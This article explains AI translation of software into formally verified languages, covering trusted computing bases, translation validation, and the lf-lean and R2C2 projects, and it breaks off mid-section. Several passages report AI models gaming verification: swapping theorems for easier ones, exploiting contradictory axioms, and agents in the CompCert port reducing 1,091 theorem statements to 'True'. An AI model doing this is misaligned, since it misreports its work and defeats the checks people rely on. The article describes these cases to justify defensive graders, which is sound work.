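# AI translation of software into formally verified languages, and the code that must still be trusted

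## The trusted computing base and the checking of translations

Software translation means rewriting a program from one programming language into another. Companies and public bodies do it to keep old systems maintainable, and increasingly to make them safer. A program in C, the language of most operating systems, can mistakenly read or overwrite memory it should leave alone. Rust, a newer language, rules out most such errors before the program runs. Large language models now do a growing share of the translation. Leonardo de Moura, the original designer of the Lean language, reports in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Amazon's cloud division used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL, a business language from 1959, for Toyota.

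Any translation can be wrong, and tests find only the errors they trigger. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as it should on every possible input. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs that check definitions and proofs written by people or AI models. In 2026 several groups had AI models translate programs into Lean, Rocq or Rust and write proofs that the results were correct. If a proof passes the check, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But the check depends on other things, and an error in any of them can invalidate the guarantee.

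Engineers call these other things the trusted computing base. The term comes from computer security. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and software, that enforce a security policy. In formal verification, the trusted computing base, or trusted base, is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. A component is called trusted because a fault in it could go unnoticed, not because it has been shown to be reliable. Designers therefore try to keep the trusted base small enough for people to read and test.

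### Finding a proof and checking it

Proof assistants keep their trusted base small by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. Finding a proof can take an expert months, but checking a finished one is mechanical, just as finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. De Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand lines of code, small enough to audit completely, with no need to trust the AI, the automation or the human guidance.

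The kernel relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs. In many programming languages every expression has a type, such as "integer" or "list of integers". In Lean and Rocq the statement of a theorem is also a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. To check the proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. Such expressions are usually too tedious to write by hand, so users call tactics, small programs that build them piece by piece. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what must still be trusted in a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof. It points out that a tactic can work in any way, even by calling outside tools, without enlarging the trusted base, because the kernel checks the finished expression. For the same reason, an AI model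 that writes proofs does not enlarge the trusted base.

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof and that other proofs may rely on. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add their own, which is risky. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a programmer who means to assume that a natural number below 10 exists but mistypes the 10 as 0. No natural number is below 0, so the assumption is contradictory. Any statement, true or false, can then be proved from it, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader who checks the list can spot an added one.

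The kernel also cannot check whether a program's specification matches what people intended. A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do, against which the program is proved correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* section warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### Two ways to trust a translation

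A proof about a translation needs a semantics for both the source and the target language. A semantics is a mathematical definition of what a language's programs do when they run, and a processor's instructions can have one too. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) calls every translation "a place to be wrong" and summarizes the two established ways to gain confidence in one. The first is to prove the translator correct once and for all, and the second is to validate each of its runs.

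A verified translator is a translator or compiler with a proof, made once, that it preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), set out the condition for compilers, and a parallel one for validators. Write S for a source program and C for its translation:

- Verified translator: for all S and C, if Translate(S) = C, then C preserves the behaviour of S.
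- Correct validator: for all S and C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves the behaviour of S.

A verified translator may refuse a program, but it must never silently produce a wrong translation. A translator that refused every program would satisfy Leroy's condition, though it would be useless. The validator's condition does not refer to the translator, so it applies regardless of how C was produced.

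The idea of checking translations one at a time goes back to 1998, when *Translation Validation*, by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposed it as an alternative to verifying compilers. They argued that verifying a compiler requires an enormous proof, which must be redone after even a minor revision, so developers tend to stop improving the compiler. In translation validation, a separate program called the analyzer takes the source and the output of a single run and tries to establish that the output correctly implements the source. If it succeeds, it produces a detailed proof, which a deliberately primitive proof checker then checks. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. The analyzer could be arbitrarily complicated, but Pnueli and colleagues wanted the checker to be so simple as to be almost "verifiable by inspection".

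Pnueli and colleagues used the example of a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for systems that respond continually to inputs, into C. A small SIGNAL program reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1 and reads the next, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C version produces the same outputs with a loop that changes one variable at a time, and most of the states it passes through match no state of the SIGNAL program. They therefore compared the programs only at the line of the loop where the C variables all hold their values for the current step. They counted the C program as correct if the SIGNAL program could also produce the sequence of states at that line.

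This is a case of refinement, which means that the source program allows every behaviour of the translated program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, defines refinement the same way for an abstract program and its concrete version, and lists storage systems, compilers and operating-system kernels among the things engineers have verified with it.

Refinement runs in one direction because the source may allow behaviours that the translation does not have. C leaves the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression partly open, and Leroy notes that a compiler may choose one order, which gives the compiled program fewer behaviours than the source. C also has operations whose behaviour is undefined, such as division by zero, for which the language standard permits any outcome. A translation may therefore do anything on an input for which the source is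 undefined, but it must return the same value as the source wherever the source returns a definite one. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, apply a finer-grained version of this rule to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, and observe that without undefined behaviour refinement reduces to equivalence.

Translation validation requires a new proof for every translation, and no validator can settle every case, because no algorithm can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave the same way. Leroy also warned that the validator might contain a mistake and approve wrong translations. His remedy was to prove the validator correct. Alternatively, the validator can write out its reasoning as a formal proof, which a proof assistant's kernel then checks.

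### Why AI translators need validation

With an AI translator, there is little choice but to check each translation. To verify the translator itself, someone would have to state its procedure and reason about every step, and a large language model has no such procedure to state. Its output comes from billions of numbers fixed in training, and it may translate the same file differently when run twice. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) contrasts this with translators built from explicit rules, which could in theory be proved correct, although nobody has yet done so for any existing translator from C to Rust.

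Language models also make the validator's work harder. Earlier validators often relied on a compiler's output keeping much of the structure of its input, or changing it in known ways. A model translating code into natural-looking Rust may rearrange it arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues therefore use AI agents to write the proofs as well as the translations, and Rocq checks the proofs.

An untrusted proof writer has to work under rules, and Liao and colleagues spell theirs out. Their tool, Trivet, has a language model prove that LLVM's rewrites of a program preserve its meaning, or else find an input on which they do not. On 148 rewrites, half of them deliberately or mistakenly invalid, it reached a kernel-checked verdict on 147. Trivet accepts a proof of correctness from the model only if

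- the kernel accepts it,
- it contains no `sorry` or `admit`, the markers for a missing piece of proof,
- it depends on the standard axioms alone, and
- the model has left the two programs and the theorem statement unchanged.

Without the check for changes, a model could swap the theorem for an easier one, prove that, and receive the kernel's approval.

A compromise between the two methods is to turn the rewrites a language model makes repeatedly into explicit rules. *ForTress* (2026) describes a system that does this when translating Fortran, a language for scientific computing, to Python. Unlike a language model, a rule can be proved correct. Once the proof passes, it covers every case within the formal model that meets the rule's premises, and the system can reuse the rule without calling the language model.

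### Behaving like the source, and meeting a specification

A proof about a translated program may show either that the translation behaves like the source or that it meets a separate specification. In the first case, the translation keeps the source's bugs. If a billing program in C adds sales tax twice, a correct translation into Rust also adds it twice. In the second case, the proof may not involve the source at all, and the new program can differ from the old one on any number of inputs as long as it meets the specification.

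Leroy shows that if someone has already proved that the source meets a specification, and the translation preserves the source's behaviour, then the translation meets the specification too, with no further proof. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, having an AI write a fast one, and proving the two equivalent. The slow program is then both source and specification, so proving that the fast program preserves its behaviour is nearly the same as proving that the fast program meets its specification.

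People usually need to know both that a translation matches its source and that the source says what they intended, and a tool that checks one can appear to check the other. NASA uses a language called Copilot (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name) to write monitors, small programs that watch over a drone or other vehicle while it operates. The Copilot compiler turns each monitor into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues built a validator that compares the C code with the monitor (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025). One of the compiler bugs it exposed was in the sign function, which returned 1 instead of 0 for the input 0 in the generated C. Scott and colleagues treat whether a monitor enforces what its programmer intended as a separate question. One of their examples is a thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees. If the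 programmer had typed 8 by mistake, the validator would have approved C code that switched the heating on only below 8 degrees.

### An example: the average of two numbers

A very small function is enough to show the difference. In C, the average of two 32-bit integers might look like this:

```c
int32_t average(int32_t a, int32_t b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

A translator, human or AI, could plausibly turn it into this Lean function:

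```lean
def average (a b : Int) : Int := (a + b) / 2
```

The formula is the same in both languages, but its symbols have different meanings. Lean's `Int` covers all the integers, limited only by the computer's capacity, while a signed 32-bit integer in C has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is 4,000,000,000, which overflows the C type, and the C standard leaves the behavior undefined. A typical compiled program wraps the sum to a negative number and returns −147,483,648, but the standard would permit anything else as well. Lean returns 2,000,000,000. This difference does not violate refinement, because the translation may do anything where the source's behavior is undefined.

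The two functions disagree when a = −3 and b = 0. Half of −3 is −1.5, which C rounds towards zero, so the C function returns −1. Lean's `/` rounds down when the divisor is positive (Lean Language Reference, *Integers*), so the Lean function returns −2. The C function's behaviour is defined for this input, so a correct translation must also return −1, and the Lean function therefore does not refine the C function.

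Suppose an AI model has made this translation and has also proved in Lean that, for all integers a and b, the result lies between a and b. The theorem is true. If a ≤ b, then 2a ≤ a + b ≤ 2b, so half the sum lies between a and b, and rounding it down cannot take it below a, because a is an integer. The same argument with a and b swapped covers the other case. The kernel should accept the proof.

The proof guarantees that the Lean function meets one specification, for integers of any size. It does not guarantee that the Lean function behaves like the C function, and in this example the two differ. The specification is too weak to separate the right answer from the wrong one, because both −1 and −2 lie between −3 and 0. A function that ignored b and always returned a would also satisfy it. The theorem also cannot be relied on for the original C code, which can overflow and return −147,483,648,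 far outside the interval from a to b.

The repair is easy. Lean has another division function, `Int.tdiv`, which rounds towards zero.

| a and b | C | Lean with `/` | Lean with `Int.tdiv` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 and 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2,000,000,000 twice | undefined | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 |

With `Int.tdiv`, the Lean function refines the C function. Proving this in Lean requires a definition of C's 32-bit addition and division, which becomes part of the trusted base. The repaired function also keeps an odd behavior of the original. It returns −1 as the average of −3 and 0, so adding 2 to both inputs should give 1, but it returns 0 for −1 and 2. If this is considered a bug in the C function, the Lean function has the same bug, even with a proof that the translation is faithful.

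### What may remain trusted

The Lean developer Mario Carneiro listed what Lean users have to trust, and the guide *Trust* reproduces his list. The list has seven items when extended to other proof assistants and translated programs.

1. Specification. This is the statement that the proof establishes, and it may be true and still too weak, like "the result lies between a and b".
2. Semantics. The definitions of the languages or the processor inside the proof assistant have to match the real ones. Kirsch treats this match as an assumption that tests can support and no theorem can establish.
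3. Translation or import tools. Some program, such as a parser, usually has to carry the source code into the proof assistant, and if it misreads the code, the proof is about a different program. An AI translator stays off the list as long as the proof compares its output with the source.
4. Kernel and axioms. A fault in the kernel, or a contradictory axiom, can let through a proof of something false.
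5. Compiler. Lean's compiler turns a program into C, which a C compiler then turns into machine code. A program written in Rocq often passes through a tool that converts it to the language OCaml, and then through OCaml's compiler.
6. Runtime. This is the supporting code, for memory allocation and file access among other things, that a compiled program needs while it runs. Compiled Lean programs, for instance, usually leave arithmetic on large integers to a library called GMP.
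7. Operating system and hardware. They run both the proof checker and the finished program. Carneiro's list extends to "magnets on the hard drive or cosmic rays".

Few guarantees depend on all seven. Relying on the theorem about `average` does not require trusting Lean's compiler or GMP, because the kernel works directly with the function's definition. Both enter the trusted base once somebody compiles and runs the function and expects the theorem to hold for its output.

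How much this list matters for AI is open to dispute. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann was optimistic in a December 2025 blog post, which predicted that formal verification would spread widely (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). He considers writing proofs one of the best applications for language models because their fabrications do no harm there, since the checker "will reject any invalid proof" and the model has to try again. The checker is a small amount of verified code, and he thinks it is virtually impossible to get a false proof past it. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, because the properties proved may not be the ones people cared about. His argument relies on the fourth item on the list and concedes the first, and he does not discuss the rest. The Lean Language Reference is more cautious even about the fourth. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs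 with malicious ones and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels. Six projects from 2026, in which AI models translated programs or wrote proofs about them, test Kleppmann's argument.

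## A Rocq textbook translated into Lean with a proof for every statement

Kleppmann expected the difficulty in verification to move from proofs to specifications. A translation comes with a specification, since the new version should do what the old one does. In February 2026, Jason Gross and ten colleagues at Theorem, a company building AI for program verification, published *lf-lean*, which applies this idea to a whole textbook. It translates all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean, with a machine-checked proof that each translation is equivalent to the original. AI models wrote almost all of the translations and proofs.

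*Logical Foundations*, by Benjamin Pierce and others, is an interactive textbook on functional programming, type theory and reasoning about programs. Its definitions and theorems are written in Rocq and range from simple definitions, such as that of the natural numbers, to theorems that build on dozens of earlier statements. Rocq and Lean are far more alike than C and Rust, but they differ too much for one to be translated into the other by simply rewriting the text.

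The project translated the statements of the book's theorems but not their proofs. Theorem considers this safe because, with a few minor exceptions, the contents of a finished Rocq proof cannot affect the rest of the code. But anyone who wants to rely on one of the theorems in Lean has to prove it again there. Theorem offers the unproved statements as a benchmark for AI provers.

### From Rocq to Lean and back

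Theorem's system, called rocq-dove, takes each statement through five steps.

1. rocq-dove generates a theorem from the Rocq source. The theorem states that the translation, which does not exist yet, is equivalent to the source.
2. An AI model writes the Lean translation, with the theorem as a guide.
3. Two tools carry the Lean code back into Rocq. The first, lean4export, writes Lean's compiled definitions out as text, and the second, rocq-lean-import, builds matching Rocq definitions from that text.
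4. A model writes a Rocq proof that the source and the re-imported version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the theorem from step 1 and that it uses no unsupported assumptions. If a check fails, the model revises the translation or the proof and tries again.

The translation back into Rocq in step 3 is necessary because Rocq can only compare two things if both are written in Rocq. The comparison could in principle be done in Lean, but no tool converts Rocq code directly into Lean. Theorem calls this partly a historical accident. Lean reduces its recursive functions to a few simple constructions before passing them to its kernel, and Rocq can express those constructions. A tool for the opposite direction would have to handle Rocq's more complicated rules for recursion.

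In rocq-dove, the theorem comes from the source, so the model doesn't choose what to prove. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, describes this theorem as a Rocq "module type", a list of everything that a correct translation has to supply. In the example of the average of two numbers, by contrast, the model could prove a true theorem that was too weak to expose the wrong rounding.

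### The definition of equivalence

Theorem uses a looser relation than equality, called typewise isomorphism and written ≅. If the same data type appears word for word in two Rocq files, Rocq treats the copies as different types, so a type imported from Lean could never equal the original.

Two data types A and B are isomorphic if there is a function `to` from A to B and a function `from` from B to A that undo each other:

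```
from(to(a)) = a    for every a in A
to(from(b)) = b    for every b in B
```

Every member of A then has exactly one partner in B. A value a in A is defined as equivalent to a value b in B if `to(a) = b`. Type theorists call this use of `to` transport because it carries a value from one type to the other.

The condition on values rules out many wrong translations that isomorphism alone would allow. The natural numbers are isomorphic to the integers through the pairing 0 ↔ 0, 1 ↔ −1, 2 ↔ 1, 3 ↔ −2, 4 ↔ 2 and so on. Suppose a model used this pairing to translate the book's natural numbers as integers, and translated the book's addition as ordinary integer addition. In the source, 1 + 1 = 2. In the translation, 1 becomes −1, and −1 + −1 = −2, but 2 becomes 1. The two additions do not match, so the model could not complete the proof in step 4 under this pairing.

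Propositions need a stronger condition than isomorphism. A proposition's members are its proofs, which Lean treats as identical, so a true proposition is a type with exactly one member. Any two such types are isomorphic, so 1 = 1 would count as a translation of 2 = 2. As Theorem puts it, "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" as long as both were provable.

AI models do make this kind of mistake. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how AI agents directed by one expert ported the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. No automatic test checked that the port was equivalent to the source. In the first audit, reviewers found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`.

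Theorem's repair is to compare the parts of a proposition as well as the whole. Suppose the source contains F(A, B), where F is a function that builds a type out of two others. It is not enough for the translation to be some type isomorphic to F(A, B). It must have the form F′(A′, B′), with A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′, and F′ must match F on all inputs:

```
for all C, C′, D and D′:
(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′))
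```

The same idea works when the inputs are values. Suppose F is equality between two numbers, and a model translates it as a function F′ that ignores its inputs and always returns `True`. The theorem 2 + 2 = 4 would not reveal the error, since both versions are true. But the condition requires each building block to match its source even on inputs that make the source proposition false. For the inputs 1 and 2, the source proposition 1 = 2 has no proofs, while `True` has one, so they are not isomorphic and the translation fails.

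*The Marriage of Univalence and Parametricity* (2019) had already presented a related theory. It also relates types piece by piece and respects equivalences between them, so Rocq can automatically transfer definitions from one type to an equivalent one.

For some functions, how closely the translation's results must match the source's depends on where the function is used. For example, an if-then-else function returns one of two arguments, which may be numbers or types. The source and the translation must return equal results if the arguments are numbers, but only isomorphic results if they are types.

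Theorem used an axiom to resolve the remaining mismatch between the languages. Rocq has two kinds of proposition, `Prop` and `SProp`. The Rocq manual defines `SProp` as the kind in which all proofs of a proposition are interchangeable. Rocq cannot prove this in general for `Prop`, which most Rocq projects use. Lean's propositions become `SProp` in Rocq, while the textbook's are `Prop`, so Theorem assumes that the two kinds are equal. Theorem considers the axiom consistent with software verification projects, but it would contradict any source that assumes a proposition has two different proofs.

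### Details that the source leaves open

A model could also cheat by filling in something that the source deliberately leaves abstract. In Theorem's example, the source assumes as axioms that a type of real numbers exists and that it forms a complete ordered field, without defining the type. A faithful translation contains the same axioms, but a model could keep them and define the type as empty. A complete ordered field contains at least 0 and 1, so the axioms would contradict the definition, and the model could use the contradiction to prove every equivalence that rocq-dove asked for.

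This is one of several ways to get a wrong translation past a checker. The three checks in step 5 could miss it because the proof is valid, it proves the right theorem, and the source assumes the same axioms. The grader therefore adds a fourth check, that the translation does not fill in abstract details inconsistently. Theorem describes this check as usually irrelevant but sometimes essential.

### Results

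Without human help, the models translated 1,237 of the 1,276 statements and proved the translations equivalent. Six of the remaining 39 were too hard for them, and the other 33 depended on those six. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the other 33. Theorem used a mixture of frontier models because they had somewhat different strengths.

The length of a statement was the best predictor of its difficulty. Theorem rated as easy 93% of the shortest statements, which added two to four lines of new code. The share fell to half at 14 to 16 lines and to zero at 20 lines or more. The ratings reflect how much computation each statement took and how many set-ups the team had to try, not the results of a controlled test.

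About 6,000 lines of Rocq became an estimated 25,000 lines of Lean, with an estimated 215,000 lines of Rocq proof, or about 36 lines of proof for each line of source. The models translated many statements more than once, so Theorem's published dataset contains 3,018 translations, with 59,868 lines of Lean and 505,000 lines of proof. To correct for the duplicates, Theorem multiplied both line totals by 1,276/3,018. It calls the results low estimates because simpler statements have more duplicates. Theorem suspects that the Lean is four times as long as the source partly because it was easier for the models to write new versions of standard definitions than to reuse existing ones.

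Theorem acknowledges that all the statements were probably in the models' training data, and points out that proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original theorem. The same checks apply to remembered and new translations, so familiarity with the book cannot make a wrong translation pass. But that familiarity makes the 97% success rate a poor guide to how the models would have done on private code.

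A translation project without proofs shows why they are useful. For *Minif2f in Rocq* (2025), Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models to translate 478 of 488 theorem statements from a mathematics benchmark into Rocq. Experts checked 150 of the translations and found three errors. If the other 328 contain errors at the same rate, six or seven remain, and only further reading would find them.

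### Translating one statement at a time

Over 90% of the book's statements depend on at least one earlier statement. A theorem about sorting a list, for example, needs the definitions of lists, numbers, order and sorting. Statements depend on 6.4 earlier ones on average, about one in six depends on more than ten, and the maximum is 61.

Theorem estimates that the obvious approach, giving a model a statement with everything it depends on and asking for the whole translation and proof at once, would have succeeded for less than 20% of the statements. Each additional dependency that a model had to solve cut the number of successes to about a third, so five more made success roughly 240 times rarer. No model succeeded when it attempted more than nine dependencies at once.

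Theorem instead had the models work through the book piece by piece. For each new statement, a model received files with the finished translations and proofs of everything the statement depended on. It had to translate only the new statement and prove the translation equivalent to the original, and it could use the earlier equivalence proofs. Rocq checks that the pieces fit together, so once every piece passes, the whole translation is correct. Theorem calls the finished pieces "trusted interfaces", but they do not enlarge the trusted base, because each has its own proof.

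The weakness of this method is that one missing piece blocks everything that depends on it. Six hard statements blocked 33 others in this way.

### The 350-fold speed-up

Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the same work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 5,500 hours, or 367 times the 15 hours that people spent on the six hard statements. Theorem rounds this factor to 350.

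The estimate allows three months for writing the translations, at 100,000 lines of Lean a year, and another 2.5 years for proving them correct. The second figure comes from a survey of large verification projects, including CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, that found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. These are lines of the program itself, but the time includes writing its specification and proofs as well. Yet Theorem applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof and writes that they would take roughly 2.5 person-years. At that rate they would take 84 person-years. Only the 6,000 lines of source give a result close to the published one.

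| Lines counted | Lines per person-year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 of Rocq source | 2,558 | 2.3 |
| 25,000 of Lean | 2,558 | 9.8 |
| 215,000 of proof | 2,558 | 84 |
| 215,000 of proof | 14,000 | 15 |

The rate in the last row comes from the first version of CompCert, which, according to Wang and colleagues, had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. This rate is a better match for proof lines because most of a verified compiler's Rocq code is specification and proof.

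The median applies to source lines, so 2.5 years may be a reasonable guess even though the stated derivation is wrong, but it is probably a little high. Showing that two closely matching definitions agree is more repetitive than proving a compiler correct, and a person would not need 215,000 lines to do it. Gross notes that more compact solutions are possible.

A larger problem for the comparison is that the 15 hours exclude the time spent building the specification generator, the grader and the software that ran the models, and extracting the statements from the book. Theorem's list of contributions divides that work among eight people. If it took, say, one person-year, the speed-up for this first book was less than threefold. The time spent building the tools becomes small per translation only if they are used for many more translations.

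Theorem also concludes that AI is improving at verified programming faster than expected. It fitted a curve to the length of the tasks that AI could complete in four verification benchmarks, where length is the time a task takes a person. Three of the benchmarks were older, so the faster trend depends on the fourth, lf-lean, alone.

### What remains trusted

Nobody has to trust the models, or the people who solved the six hard statements. Someone who relies on the equivalence proofs does have to trust the following:

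- The Rocq kernel.
- The definition of typewise isomorphism and the part of rocq-dove that generates the theorems. A mistake here could weaken all 1,276 theorems at once.
- The export and import tools, lean4export and rocq-lean-import.
- The grader, including its check on abstract details.
- The axiom that equates `Prop` with `SProp`, and any axioms in the book itself.
- The operating system and hardware that run all of this.

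The translation can be checked without trusting a compiler or runtime for the translated code, because the proofs compare definitions and nobody has to run the result. Anyone who relies on Lean proofs of the translated theorems must also trust Lean's kernel. Any error in the book would reappear in a faithful Lean translation.

The import tool deserves particular attention because it has to reconcile two logics. *Alpha Announcement*, a forum post about an early version for Lean 3, describes some of the adjustments this required. Lean lets one general definition apply to both data types and propositions, which Rocq does not allow, so the tool made separate copies of such definitions. It also needed a version of Rocq with an extra rule about equality. For some types that Lean accepts and Rocq rejects, the tool switched off Rocq's universe check, which guards against paradoxes caused by types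 that contain themselves. The tool has changed since then, and Rocq's package directory lists it as version 0.0.1. Theorem keeps its own modified copy. An auditor would have to find out which adjustments remain in the version the project used.

### One specification generator for many programs

Theorem claims more generally that rocq-dove keeps the work of human oversight constant, however many programs the models translate. If people had to write and review a specification for every program, their work would grow with the number of programs. With rocq-dove, which Theorem calls a task-level specification generator, people review the definition of a correct translation once, and the tool then generates a specification for any Rocq source.

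For the textbook this is accurate, since no one had to decide what "correct" meant for each of the 1,276 statements. The CompCert port indicates how much review such a generator could save. It involved the same two languages and 149,038 lines of Rocq, about 25 times as many as the textbook. AI agents rebuilt the compiler's proofs in Lean, a step lf-lean did not attempt for the textbook, but Wang and colleagues have no proof that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. They relied on audits and tests, and about 59% of all the text the models processed went to reviewing and repairing the definitions. Two faults still surfaced later. In one, a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions and become false, and the agents discovered this only when they tried to prove it. A test like rocq-dove's would have rejected that statement, and the 1,091 copies of `True`, without any review.

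The same port contains a case that would be hard for rocq-dove. CompCert uses an infinite list of events to describe a program that never stops. Rocq has a data type for such lists, but the version of Lean the agents used did not, so they represented the list as a function that returns the event at each position. To prove the two representations isomorphic, a model would have to show that converting a list into a function and back gives the original list. Rocq can prove that the two lists have the same event at every position, but it does not automatically treat such lists as equal. The proof would need another axiom or a looser definition of equivalence, and people would have to review either one.

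Strictness also affects the quality of the code. Gross adds a "very big" caveat to the project's success: the test pushes models to copy the structure of the source, even where a Lean programmer would write something different. Spitters (2026), in *Porting from rocq*, asked the maintainers of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, about bringing over work from Rocq. One of them, Chris Henson, said he would welcome ports that were idiomatic, "i.e. not fully AI translated". Spitters wondered how anyone could justify porting several hundred thousand lines without AI help. The textbook now has a separate Lean edition for teaching, *Software Foundations in Lean*, which lists Pierce among its contacts. Its version of *Logical Foundations* is complete.

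Theorem expects the approach to extend beyond translation to optimisation and refactoring, where the new program should also behave like the old one. It also argues that much of the work of adding features to a complex program consists of changes that preserve existing behaviour, but offers no measurements. Any new behaviour needs a new specification. For translation, rocq-dove covers only one pair of languages, and lf-lean tested it on one textbook. In January 2026 Gross named Flocq, a Rocq library for floating-point arithmetic, as the next candidate, and Theorem later turned to compiled libraries.

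Each new source language needs its own method for representing programs in the proof assistant. The textbook was already Rocq code, so rocq-dove could state its theorems about the source directly. A C program would first need a semantics of C in Rocq, and that semantics would become part of the trusted base.

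## C programs translated into Rust and proved to behave the same

R2C2, a tool that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, proves in Rocq that a Rust translation behaves as its C original allows. It compiles both programs into an intermediate language that the C and Rust compilers share, and AI agents write a proof about the compiled versions, so it doesn't need a formal semantics of C or Rust. An AI model translated 519 small C programs into Rust, and R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct.

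Rust's compiler does not guarantee that a translated program behaves like the C original. Rust is memory-safe, but it is not a proof language like Lean or Rocq, and its compiler accepts programs that compute the wrong answer. If a model translated a sorting function into one that returned the list unsorted, the result would compile. To prove anything about a Rust program, someone has to represent it in a proof assistant. The rule-based tool Aeneas does this from the program's source, while R2C2 uses its compiled form and gets its guarantee from a proof in Rocq.

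### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

R2C2's theorem states that the Rust program refines the C program. Kim and colleagues define this through traces. A trace is the record of one run: each interaction with the outside world, such as receiving an input or reading a file, and then the value the program returns. Beh(P) is the set of all traces that a program P can produce. The Rust program refines the C program if every Rust trace is also a C trace:

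```
Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)
```

For example, a C function might receive a list of numbers and report whether any number occurs twice. One of its traces would be "input [3, 1, 3], result true". If the Rust translation returned false for this list, it would have the trace "input [3, 1, 3], result false". The C program has no such trace, so the inclusion would fail.

The same definition covers undefined behaviour, for which the C standard permits any outcome. R2C2 treats a C program that reaches undefined behaviour as having every possible trace from that point on, so the C program's traces include those of the Rust program, whatever it does on such an input.

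If the Rust program reached undefined behaviour on an input for which the C program has a definite result, its set of traces would include some that the C program's set lacks, so a proof of inclusion rules this out. But if users depend on the negative number that an old C program has always produced by wrapping around on signed overflow, which C leaves undefined, a proved translation may return a different number.

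### Compiling both programs to LLVM IR

The inclusion only makes sense if the traces of both programs use the same terms. Researchers have written separate formal semantics for C and Rust, which model values, operations and memory differently.

Clang, a widely used C compiler, and rustc, the standard Rust compiler, are both built on LLVM. They translate programs into its intermediate representation, LLVM IR, which resembles the instructions of an idealised processor, before producing machine code. R2C2 compiles the C and Rust programs to LLVM IR and compares them there, using a single semantics adapted from Vellvm, an existing Rocq definition of LLVM IR.

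In LLVM IR, some operations, such as division by zero, cause undefined behaviour immediately, while others produce a value called poison. For example, an addition that the compiler has marked as never overflowing returns poison if it does overflow. Poison spreads through later calculations and causes undefined behaviour only where a real value is required, such as in choosing a branch. If the C function returns poison, R2C2 lets the Rust function return any value.

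Kim and colleagues explain their method with a function called `has_duplicate`. In slightly adapted form, the C version is:

```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int s[n];                        // room for a copy of a
    memcpy(s, a, n * sizeof(int));   // copy the numbers
    sort(s, s + n);                  // equal numbers are now neighbours
    for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
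        if (s[i - 1] == s[i]) return true;
    return false;
}
```

The Rust translation uses the same idea but looks quite different:

```rust
fn has_duplicate(a: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut s = a.to_vec();              // copy the numbers
    s.sort();
    s.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])   // any two equal neighbours?
}
```

The C function receives an array's address and length as separate values. It keeps its copy of the array on the stack, the memory a function uses while it runs. The Rust function receives the address and length as one value and keeps its copy in a `Vec`, a growable list that stores its contents on the heap, the memory for longer-lived data. Compilation removes some of the differences between the two versions. For example, the Rust source has no explicit loop, but rustc compiles its calls to `windows` and `any` into one.

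R2C2 wraps each compiled function in a small program called a driver. The C and Rust drivers receive the same list of numbers, lay it out in memory in the format their language uses, and run the function. They then read back the returned value and the final contents of the input array, so a translation that wrongly changed the caller's array would also fail.

### One list in two layouts

Even in LLVM IR, the two copies of the list have different layouts. The C array is a row of numbers starting at some address. The Rust `Vec` is a record with three fields: the capacity, the address of a row of numbers, and the length. The proof has to connect the two, and Kim and colleagues do this by defining when each layout represents a list `vs`:

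```
Array at p, length n:  n is the length of vs, and
                       address p + 4i holds vs[i], for 0 ≤ i < n
Vec at h:              h holds (capacity, d, n), and
                       the array at d of length n represents vs
```

The factor of 4 is the size of one number in bytes. If the C array and the `Vec` both represent [3, 1, 3], the proof can treat them as the same list and ignore their layouts. Kim and colleagues call the shared list a common abstraction. R2C2 has four others, for strings, records, two-dimensional tables and files.

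The same approach handles library functions. The C `sort` takes the addresses of the start and end of the array, while the Rust one takes an address and a length. R2C2 describes both as leaving the same numbers in the array, in sorted order. A list of integers has only one sorted order, so if the two arrays represented the same list before the calls, they still do afterwards. The proof doesn't depend on which sorting algorithm either library uses.

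### A chain with one new link

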